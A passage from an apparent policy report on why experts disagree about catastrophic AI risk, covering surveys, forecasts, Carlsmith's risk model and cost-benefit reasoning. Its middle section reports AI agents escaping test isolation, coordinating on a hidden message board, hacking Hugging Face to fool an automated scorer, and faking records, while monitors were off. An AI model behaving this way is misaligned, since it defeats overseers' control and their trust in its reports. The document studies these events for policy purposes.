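The evidence for this explanation is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was -0.23, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Causation may also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. An experiment within the survey could have separated the two explanations. Field randomly assigned each respondent a short text, either one of three warnings (one by Stuart Russell) or a magazine article that never mentioned existential risk, and then asked for the ratings again. Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but the differences between texts were not statistically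 significant. Respondents read for only five minutes, so the result doesn't refute Field's explanation, but it suggests that a good briefing paper is unlikely to bring the two camps together.

The sample also limits what the survey can show. Only about one person in ten replied, and people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Most of the safety researchers came from a single Cambridge fellowship programme, which also funded the study. Their averages are all exact multiples of one-seventh, so they are probably based on seven people, and the industry averages are probably based on fourteen. The survey is useful for seeing which beliefs go together, but a government cannot use it to estimate what share of experts hold them. All the respondents also answered before the AI agents of 2026 existed.

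### Earlier estimates of catastrophe

Two older studies that people still quote asked for probabilities of disaster. One of them, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), reports a late 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of something extremely bad.

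The survey's results also suggest that risk estimates depend on how the question is worded. Respondents asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity gave a median answer of 5%. A different set of respondents, asked about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%. The second probability cannot be higher than the first, because it covers only one of the possible causes. Naming the cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. A gap between 5% and 10% in two different surveys may therefore reflect only the wording of their questions.

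In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and about 2%. The participants debated for months but barely changed their estimates.

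It isn't clear which group to believe. The experts knew more about AI, but some may have entered the field because they were already worried. The superforecasters had earned their record mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved quickly, and nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction. One of the tournament's shorter-term questions was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, and it happened in July 2025. The experts were closer, but they also thought it unlikely. This result is little direct evidence about extinction risk, but it weakens the argument that low estimates from good forecasters should settle the matter.

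### Newer surveys and warnings

The same institute now runs a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its latest general update, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), gives no probability of catastrophe but tracks how important panelists expect AI to become. They placed AI on a ten-level scale, on which credit cards are level 7, electricity is level 8, agriculture is level 9, and events like the rise of humans are level 10. Experts gave AI a 35% chance of being at level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. Many of the same people had answered nine months earlier, so the institute could separate changes of mind from changes in who was on the panel. The average expected level rose by 0.20 among experts, 0.39 among superforecasters and only 0.07 among the public, which left experts and superforecasters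 closer together.

These forecasts go out of date quickly. In the same wave, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the testing organisation METR reported that a model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that two well-known AI forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved their expected dates for AGI later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026.

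In August 2026, Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 1,334 of its employees and 10,980 US adults, according to a Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do but different expectations of its progress. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. So the staff and the public seem to reason alike about what capable AI would do to jobs, but disagree about how capable it will be. The key findings concern capabilities and work, so the 91% does not measure fear of AI.

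The newest estimates of the chance of catastrophe itself come from individuals. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) adds that a colleague had just resigned over similar concerns. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Paul Christiano gave no percentage, but *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful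 risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

The views of three prominent people can't show what the whole field thinks, and people who expect no catastrophe rarely make the news by saying so. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) gives some sign that the unease is wider. It describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. But this policy preference doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is. A researcher might want to slow down at a 2% risk, or press on at 20% because someone less careful would otherwise develop the technology first.

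### Why the numbers are hard to compare

Averaging these estimates would be misleading because they answer different questions, beginning with what counts as the disaster. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population but leaves room for recovery, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. An existential catastrophe in this sense need not kill anyone, since a permanent totalitarian regime would count. Hubinger's estimate was for everyone dying, while Christiano's was for permanently losing control, which people might survive. In the 2022 tournament, changing only the outcome being forecast, from extinction to the death of a tenth of humanity, multiplied the experts' median by four and the superforecasters' by more than five.

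The time span matters even more. Hubinger's 10% covers ten years, while the superforecasters' 0.38% covers the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. His estimate is about 26 times theirs in total, but if their risk is spread evenly over the period, it comes to about 0.05% per decade and the ratio is closer to 200. An even spread is a doubtful assumption, since most people who fear AI think the danger is concentrated around the time when AI overtakes human ability. A reader can't really tell how far apart the forecasters are without knowing when each expects that to happen.

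Many estimates also carry conditions that headlines leave out. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, assuming that it did, a median date of 2050. The panel is often said to expect AGI in 2050, but combining the two answers puts the point at which AGI becomes more likely than not some years later, in the 2050s. The question was also about opinion, because it asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* recounts that the institute had to revise its earlier report on these forecasts after an error over this kind of framing.

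For a government, the most important unstated assumption in a risk estimate is how it will act itself. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of catastrophe if governments do nothing and 2% if they regulate well, and thinks the two cases equally likely. Her overall estimate is 11%. A minister who reads this as the risk of doing nothing will underestimate that risk by almost half, and one who reads it as the risk that remains after regulation will think that risk is more than five times as high as she does. Two forecasters with the same beliefs about AI can also give different overall estimates because one thinks good regulation is more likely.

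Risk estimates are even harder to compare when people give them in words instead of numbers. About two-thirds of Americans in one poll saw a "moderate" risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). One respondent may mean 1% by "moderate" and another 30%, and Christiano's "meaningful" could fall anywhere in between.

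### How small differences multiply

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith showed where such estimates can come from by dividing one route to catastrophe before 2070 into six steps and giving each a probability, assuming all the earlier steps had happened. The last column below is an interpretation of where people are most likely to disagree.

| Step | Carlsmith's figure | Likely point of dispute |
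|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes feasible to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its strategic position | 65% | How fast AI advances |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use such systems | 80% | Whether simpler tools would do |
| 3. Building ones that never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that look attractive but might | 40% | How hard alignment is |
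| 4. Some systems in use do seek power, and cause enormous damage | 65% | Whether tests and early accidents lead to repairs |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Whether people can still stop it |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | What makes a future good or bad |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. He also published reviews of the report, in which the reviewers' overall estimates ranged from far below 1% to more than 75%.

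Someone who thinks each of the six steps is 80% likely multiplies the six probabilities and gets about 26%. Someone who gives each step 30% gets about 0.07%. The totals differ by a factor of 360, so one person will sound like an alarmist and the other like a denier, even though their disagreement about each step is an ordinary one between "probably" and "probably not". If they differed on just one step and both gave 80% to the rest, their totals would be 26% and 10%, and they would probably favour many of the same precautions.

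If each of the two people has an equal chance of being right about the whole picture, the correct total is the average of 26% and 0.07%, which is 13%. An official who can't tell which of them is right might instead split the difference at each step, using 55% six times, and get a total of about 3%. That is too low because it ignores the link between the steps. If the worried person is right about alignment, she is more likely to be right about the off switch too.

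Critics say Carlsmith's method is prone to an error that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about AI, calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People tend to avoid giving very high probabilities, so splitting any claim into enough steps can make it look unlikely. The sceptic who gives 30% to each of six steps would get 2.7% if the same story were split into three steps and he still gave each 30%. People also find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier steps have already happened. If companies had built power-seeking AIs and released them despite the danger, that would suggest people would respond less competently than expected, so the estimates for steps 4 and 5 should go up.

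The six steps also describe only one route. They leave out misuse and the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which no AI needs to seek power, so a very low total is no reason to dismiss those dangers. The method works well for finding the crux of a disagreement. Two people who fill in the table might see that they agree on steps 1 to 4 and focus their discussion on step 5.

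### Conceptual, factual and social drivers

Some of the difference is conceptual, meaning that people lack shared terms or a shared way of thinking about the question. For example, they define both the disaster and AGI differently. An AI that outdid every scientist but couldn't run a law office would be AGI for Field but not for the Forecasting Research Institute, which requires AGI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Field's distinction between tools and agents is also partly conceptual, since people can watch the same program work through a task and disagree about whether it has a goal. Better definitions alone won't fix the deeper problem that nobody may yet have the right concepts. Companies are starting to pursue recursive self-improvement, the runaway process that Good described in 1965, but Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement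 Safe?* that researchers lack clear frameworks for thinking about how it would probably turn out.

Most of the large gaps look like disagreements about facts. The groups in Field's survey gave very different answers on whether existing methods lead to AGI, how fast, and whether people could stop a system that resisted them. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, found them split on the risks of recursive improvement, its timing, and whether it is possible at all. The comparison of Anthropic's staff with the public also points to facts, since the two groups shared a view of the present but differed about the next four years. Events can settle some of these disagreements, as they did with the mathematics olympiad. But no one can safely test at full scale whether humanity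 could regain control from a powerful AI, which is what people most want to know.

Social drivers affect who answers, what they have read and whom they are willing to agree with. People become safety researchers partly because they are worried about AI, and then work among others who are. Anthropic's staff use AI more effectively than most people, or believe they do. 59% of them said it cut a task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use it at work. The way people write about risk also matters. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), thinks that some of the least sensible voices came to dominate the debate in 2023 and 2024, with language reminiscent of religion or science fiction, and that a backlash was inevitable. One of Field's respondents dismissed the assigned text as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

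Values affect both Carlsmith's sixth step and the choice of what to worry about. When Anthropic (2026) asked nearly 52,000 Americans about their fears, the most common was losing jobs to AI (64%), followed by people becoming mentally dependent on it (56%). The public is more pessimistic than experts on many such questions. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that Americans fear AI is fundamentally uncontrollable, while insiders are deeply optimistic. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds wide gaps between the public and experts over employment, the economy and healthcare. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, 57.5% of experts but only 42% of the public expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years. An expert can hold that view and still fear extinction, because a future that will probably go well may also have a 10%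 chance of going terribly.

Interests, the rival explanation for political deadlock, only partly explain these estimates. Industry respondents were the most likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, as one would expect of people whose income depends on AI. But academics, whose pay depends on it less, were not far behind, and industry respondents were also the least likely to call safety work a waste of time. Hubinger and Nanda are both paid by AI companies. Interests may affect how people act on an estimate more than they affect the estimate itself. Anthropic's investor prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and, The Straits Times reports, also stresses that the company must keep releasing new models to stay competitive.

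## How disagreement about evidence delays action

Until 2026, officials could answer warnings about loss of control by pointing out that nothing of the kind had happened outside a laboratory. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), some security experts thought officials would act only after a real accident, a "Three Mile Island for AI". The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 led to much stricter rules for US reactors. A serious accident happened in the summer of 2026, and experts then disagreed about what it was evidence of.

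### The Hugging Face incident

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training new AI models for internal research. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company meant most of the agents running on these models to work separately, and many to work without internet access. The agents got around both limits and began leaving messages for one another on a shared part of the company's infrastructure. One internal team noticed some of this in late May. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders who responded didn't know about the message board. Their repairs happened to erase it, and testing resumed.

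The tests included ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well an AI system can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had reduced its safeguards to test the models' full capabilities. There were 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, and agents that got stuck set up a new message board. Over the following days, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No human directed the individual steps. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

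The known damage was small. According to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, the intruder accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and Hugging Face found no sign of changes to its public models.

At OpenAI's request, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated how the agents had behaved. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that they identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and that 700 of these agents took part in the attack. The investigators found that the agents already knew how to produce the test answers without solving the tasks, but expected the automated scorer to notice. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how the scorer worked and then fool it, whereas early news stories said they broke in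 to steal the answers. Fooling the scorer was unnecessary, because the one OpenAI used did not check how an agent had got its answer. Some agents that came across the message board refused to join in, and one called the activity "clearly unethical".

### Neglected security or learned goals

One explanation is that OpenAI neglected basic security. Klonick (2026), a law professor, argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that the models got out because "someone left the door open", and objects that OpenAI described its failure in a way that advertised the power of its product. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks ordinary engineering practice would have prevented the incident, and AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* quotes her calling talk of autonomy "a convenient framing" for the company. In *Did OpenAI's new model go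 rogue*, the computer scientist Cal Newport sees no devious new ability in a system that broke into something, because ExploitGym exists to test whether systems can do that.

The detailed reports came out four weeks after Klonick wrote and contained some of the best evidence for her side. OpenAI admitted that it had not run its monitors of the models' reasoning on these tests. Its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company repeated the test with the instructions and software normally used with ChatGPT, and found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

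Those who think the agents had learned bad goals can cite the same report. Developers train such models by trial and error, rewarding them for completing tasks, and a model may find unintended ways to earn the reward, which is called reward hacking. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating of this kind became more frequent during one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack, and that the training then reinforced it. If training produces agents whose goal is to beat the scorer, a stronger test environment will hold them only until they are capable enough to escape. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the investigators, calls relying on secure test environments alone a "losing battle" because the agents will be much more capable in six months.

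Cotra is among the most alarmed. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately to steal an answer key. She was surprised by how many there were, by their willingness to sacrifice their own tasks for the group, and by their attempts to falsify their records. About 7% of the transcripts she and her colleagues studied contained faked actions. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, this felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She fears that the next such jump could lead agents to keep a hidden foothold inside an AI company. But these agents were trying to fool a scorer, and she concedes that they made little effort to hide from people. A sceptic would dispute that a group of agents that cheats on an exam is halfway to one that deceives its owners for months. One reader of her post asked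 why OpenAI had not just disconnected the test machine from the internet.

In its September 2026 brief for the United Nations, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI accepts both explanations but considers learned goals the more serious concern. It concludes that stopping these agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones. The panel declines to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, but does not treat that uncertainty as reassuring. The brief makes no recommendations, but it reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments could adopt.

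Some readers discount the brief because of who wrote it. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Nafeez Ahmed (2026) reports close ties between the panel and donors who had financed the companies it assessed. It isn't clear which explanation such ties would favour. A finding of negligence would embarrass OpenAI, while a finding that its agents are hard to contain might frighten its investors or impress them.

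Other people dismissed the incident altogether. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* collects social media replies claiming that the attack was a marketing stunt, that a statistical system can't have intentions, or that the models were only imitating hacker stories in their training data. The columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, argues that a marketing stunt is unlikely because OpenAI failed to notice the attack for days and law enforcement got involved. He answers the other two objections by arguing that a company whose servers are under attack has little reason to care whether the attacker is sentient or where it got the idea.

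Part of the argument was about the word "rogue", and dropping the word could settle most of that part. The cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward told Scientific American that the agent had "not gone rogue", because it did what it was asked, even though it cheated to do it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted the word if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it meant a machine with malicious goals.

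The two main explanations of the July attack are compatible, since either a properly sealed test environment or agents with no tendency to leave it would have prevented the attack. But if negligence was the main cause, companies with good monitoring should have few such incidents even as their models improve, whereas if training was the main cause, careful companies will have them too. One incident at a careless company cannot show which prediction is right.

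The choice still affects which law people ask for. Klonick wants mandatory incident reports, independent audits of how companies test their models, security standards for those tests, and liability for harm to third parties. She thinks the "kill switch" bill, which two members of Congress proposed the day after OpenAI's disclosure, solves a problem the incident did not reveal. But the diagnosis does not fully determine the remedy. Like Klonick, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, would hold companies liable for the harm they cause, but in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* he also wants the industry to slow down or pause.

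### Why one event need not bring people together

It is tempting to conclude that at least one side is ignoring the evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, shows that this need not be so. It is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (how likely the evidence is if the danger is real ÷ how likely it is if the danger is not real)

Suppose the incident was three times as likely in a world where advanced AI will escape human control as in a world where it won't. Someone who began by giving loss of control a 1% chance had odds of 1 to 99, which become 3 to 99, or about 3%. Someone who began at 50% had even odds, which become 3 to 1, or 75%. Both gave the evidence the same weight and neither made a mistake, but the gap between them grew from 49 percentage points to 72.

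People may also disagree that the ratio is three. A reader who agrees with Klonick might think that a company this careless would have had such an accident whether or not advanced AI is controllable in the long run. That reader would put the ratio at one and keep the same estimate. The ratio can also be below one. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* reports security researchers' view that the attack was loud, relied on old techniques and should have been stopped. Someone might take that as a sign that dangerous AI will be noticed while it is still weak enough to fix. If she thinks such a clumsy attack is three times more likely in a world where people keep control, the incident should lower her estimate from 50% to 25%. Cotra, by contrast, doubts that there will be another warning this clear.

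Distrust has a similar effect. The investigators had six days and relied on AI agents to review the material, including one that had taken part in the attack. They don't believe it deceived them, but Axios reports that they have no way to confirm this. Readers who think the investigators, the UN panel or OpenAI would have published much the same findings whatever the truth was should barely change their views. So distrust can look exactly like a disagreement about evidence, even though it belongs to the rival explanation for political deadlock.

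More incidents would eventually persuade some skeptics. Someone who sees a 1% chance that the danger is real, and thinks each incident is three times as likely if it is, would pass 50% at the fifth incident. But the five would have to be independent, and a series of break-ins caused by the same gap in one company's monitoring would be little more evidence than a single break-in. Someone who thinks incidents are equally likely whether or not the danger is real would not change her mind even after fifty. Useful evidence for her would be an incident at a company that had taken every precaution she asked for.

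### When disagreement about the probability matters

A government doesn't need its advisers to agree on a probability, only on whether to act. A simple cost-benefit rule is to adopt a measure if

p × r × H > C

where p is the probability of the disaster, r is the share of that risk the measure would remove, H is the size of the harm, and C is the cost of the measure in the same units. The left side is the harm the measure can be expected to prevent.

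If a measure costs 1 and removes a fifth of the risk of a harm of 1,000, it is worth adopting when p, the probability of the harm without the measure, is above 1 ÷ (0.2 × 1,000), or 0.5%. The table shows the result for three people.

| Estimate of p | Expected harm prevented | Cost | Adopt the measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 1 | No |
| 2% | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| 20% | 40 | 1 | Yes |

The people at 2% and 20% could argue for years about their tenfold difference, but both should vote for the measure. The people at 0.1% and 20% should vote differently. Under this rule, a disagreement about the probability matters only when the estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The median estimates of extinction risk in the 2022 forecasting tournament, 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters, are on opposite sides here. If the measure removed 30% of the risk, the threshold would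 drop to about 0.33%, and both estimates would be above it.

The rule also shows why an event can change someone's vote even if people's estimates remain far apart. Suppose someone who puts the probability of a dangerous world at 0.3% thinks the Hugging Face incident was three times as likely in that world as in a safe one. Her estimate rises to about 0.9%. A colleague at 50% would find her as complacent as before, but her estimate has crossed the threshold at which her vote changes.

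Disagreement about r, the share of the risk a measure removes, can be as damaging as disagreement about p, the probability of disaster. If the measure removed only 1% of the risk, the threshold for adopting it would rise to 10%, and people who put p at 2% and 20% would now disagree about whether to adopt it. The explanations of the incident matter mainly because they affect estimates of r. Klonick and Cotra could agree on the probability of disaster and still disagree about a law on secure test environments, because Klonick expects it to address the real problem and Cotra expects agents to outgrow it.

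The rule can justify almost anything if H is large enough. Someone who counts harm to all future generations might set H at a million instead of a thousand, which lowers the threshold to 0.0005%. Nobody can tell whether the probability of an unprecedented event is above or below that. Critics are right to distrust a method that favours whoever imagines the biggest disaster. The rule is more useful when the threshold is high enough that informed people can judge whether the probability exceeds it.

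### Acting now or waiting to learn

The rule compares acting with never acting, but most opponents of a law say they want to wait. Waiting may avoid a measure that turns out to be unnecessary, and the rule leaves out that benefit.

Suppose everyone will know for certain in a year whether the danger is real, and a measure adopted then would work as well as one adopted today. For the person who puts the probability of danger at 2%, acting now has an expected value of 0.02 × 200 − 1 = 3. Waiting has an expected value of 0.02 × (200 − 1) = 3.98, because she would adopt the measure only if the danger proved real. She should wait, even though the measure passes the cost-benefit test today.

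This changes when irreversible harm may occur before the question is settled. If there is a 10% chance that next year will be too late should the danger be real, waiting is worth about 3.6 to the person at 2%, which is still better than acting now. For the person at 20%, acting now is worth 39 and waiting about 35.8, so she should act. Two people who agree that a measure is worth adopting can therefore still disagree about when to adopt it. This qualifies the claim that only the threshold matters, and disagreement about timing probably describes many real disputes better than a split between believers and deniers.

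Laws can be hard to undo as well. Klonick cites website cookie notices, which survive although people know they achieve little, because replacing a bad rule is harder than starting from nothing. This is a reason to wait before adopting a permanent rule, but a weaker one for delaying a measure that expires unless legislators renew it.

The example also overstated how much people would learn in a year. They won't get certainty, and ordinary evidence may be too weak to change anyone's decision. To bring the person at 20% below the 0.5% threshold, new findings would have to be about 50 times more likely if the danger were not real than if it were. If no study due next year could be that strong, she gains nothing by waiting for it. People also learn nothing by waiting unless someone collects the evidence and passes it on. OpenAI's staff saw the first signs of trouble about six weeks before the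 attack on Hugging Face, but neither the outside world nor the leaders who handled the July outage could learn from those signs.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

The International AI Safety Report calls the choice between acting early and waiting for proof the "evidence dilemma". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes a warning from the Safety Report's first edition that early measures based on limited evidence "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary". The UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026 instead stresses the danger of waiting. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel's report warns that clear evidence may arrive only after the time to act has passed.

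Many people favour waiting for better evidence. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models, writing that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". The investor Martin Casado wanted no new rules until people understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of the probability of a catastrophe from AGI are meaningless because there are no past cases to check them against.

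A good argument supports these statements. The cost of a rule is fairly certain, while its benefit depends on guesses about a technology that nobody has built. Officials who don't know how a disaster would happen can't tell which measure would prevent it, so any estimate of how much a measure would reduce the risk is as speculative as the estimate of the risk itself. The wrong measure may even add to the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that restricting AI to a few companies would do this. If legislators acted on harms merely because experts could imagine them, they would have no principled way to choose among them.

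Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) collect and answer these statements in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They agree that evidence is indispensable but argue that demanding too much of it before acting makes evidence harder to get. The existing evidence is skewed because companies choose what to disclose. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. The evidence also overrepresents harms that are easy to measure and harms that have happened before. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and an inspector who relied only on its flight record would have been most confident just before the tenth launch.

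They argue that industries have historically used calls for more research to delay regulation. To illustrate this, they present three unattributed quotations that are hard to tell apart and invite the reader to guess the source of each. One comes from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the third from a 2024 letter by members of Congress against SB 1047.

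The tobacco and fossil fuel cases show that an argument for delay can serve an industry, but not that the argument is wrong. The danger in those cases turned out to be real, but people asking for more evidence about an imaginary danger would have sounded the same. The evidence was also better than it is for advanced AI. By 1965 researchers had counted many deaths among smokers, but there have been no losses of control over superhuman machines to count. The argument about disclosure is stronger because it doesn't depend on the analogy. If companies hold the evidence and have reasons to keep it private, waiting for it is a bad plan whether the danger is large or small.

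Casper and colleagues conclude that the first aim of regulation should be to find and study risks. They separate substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it, and list 15 regulatory goals that would produce evidence. They mainly criticized a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 others asked that risks "meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt highly committal policies. Casper and colleagues found the article's recommendations too vague to use. They also noted that five of its authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. A note was later added to the article saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but not what those affiliations were.

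The two camps have since moved closer. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue that policy should both draw on scientific evidence and help generate it. They treat disagreement among experts as a reason for policymakers to speed up the production of evidence. All five authors whom Casper and colleagues had criticised also signed this article, as did Narayanan. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* likewise calls for mechanisms that generate evidence "actively and frequently". Both camps could therefore support a duty to report incidents, even though one expects the reports to reveal serious danger and the other may expect them to reassure people.

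Better evidence won't necessarily produce agreement. Stanford HAI's *Top scholars call for evidence-based approach to AI policy* admits that consensus will be hard to reach because of "striking divides" among AI researchers. Under Bayes' rule, people who disagree about what an incident implies can read a thousand incident reports and still disagree. Reports are most useful if people say beforehand what they would count as a sign of danger.

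### Who has to produce the evidence

When the evidence is poor, the decision to act depends heavily on the burden of proof, which a society sets before it looks at a particular case. Criminal courts set it very high because they consider it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. If legislators required proof that an AI catastrophe was more likely than not, they would reject the measure in the example above even at a probability of 40%, when the losses it could be expected to prevent would be 80 times its cost.

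Some laws place the burden of proof on the producer. A drug company must show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, while a software company can usually sell a product until someone shows that it does harm. According to Xinhua, Bengio said in the press release for the UN panel's preliminary report that science currently cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. If nobody can prove safety, applying the drug rule strictly to frontier AI would amount to a ban. Regulators would have similar trouble proving danger, so requiring them to prove it before acting would in effect permit frontier AI. Each side can therefore get the policy it wants by shifting the burden of proof to the other, even if nobody learns anything new about AI.

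A less arbitrary approach is to ask for more evidence for measures that would cost more. The 2024 article by Bommasani and colleagues comes close to this by setting a high standard for highly committal policies, and the threshold in the cost-benefit rule also rises with the cost, C. But that threshold falls as the possible harm grows. Someone who adjusts for cost but not for harm will ask for as much evidence about a danger to everyone as about a danger to a few.

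The way evidence reaches officials makes the burden harder to meet. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments to US federal agencies, notes that no single body is positioned to form an expert consensus on AI. It distinguishes issue advocates, who offer evidence that narrows the choice toward the policy they want, from honest brokers, who offer evidence that widens it. The UN brief, which gives options but no recommendations, is closer to honest brokering, while a company's account of its own accident is almost bound to be closer to advocacy.

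If confusion were the only obstacle, AI companies would have little reason to resist rules that merely produce evidence. Their conduct so far has been mixed. OpenAI published a 37-page report on the incident and gave outside investigators about 1,300 records of what its agents had done, including their raw reasoning, which METR called an excellent precedent. But the company left out the instructions it had given the agents, as Forlini points out. It also asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, although its staff had seen agents breaking the rules in May.

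## How unclear terms weaken laws

Klonick wants a rule requiring AI companies to report their accidents, and people who expect the reports to be reassuring could vote for it too. But the rule can't become law until someone defines what counts as an accident.

### From a duty to a definition

A law that imposes a duty has to define what triggers it. Suppose a statute requires developers to report any loss of control within 15 days. A company's lawyers can't tell when the 15 days begin until they know what "loss of control" means, and the official definitions conflict. The UN panel's definition would probably cover even a brief lapse like the one in Summer Yue's inbox. A service whose agents handle ten million tasks a day, and briefly escape control in one of every 10,000, would then have to file a thousand reports a day. Under the International AI Safety Report's narrower 2026 wording, the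 regulator would learn of a failure only when little could still be done about it.

Legislators can also leave "frontier AI" undefined, which lets companies decide what it covers. Cautious companies will report too much and careless ones too little, so the regulator will learn most about the companies that need the least watching. If the regulator takes a careless company to court, the judge may go by common usage rather than expert usage. Matthijs Maas (2023) notes in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review for the Institute for Law & AI, that courts in many countries read legal terms by their widely shared "ordinary meaning". "Frontier AI" probably has no such meaning.

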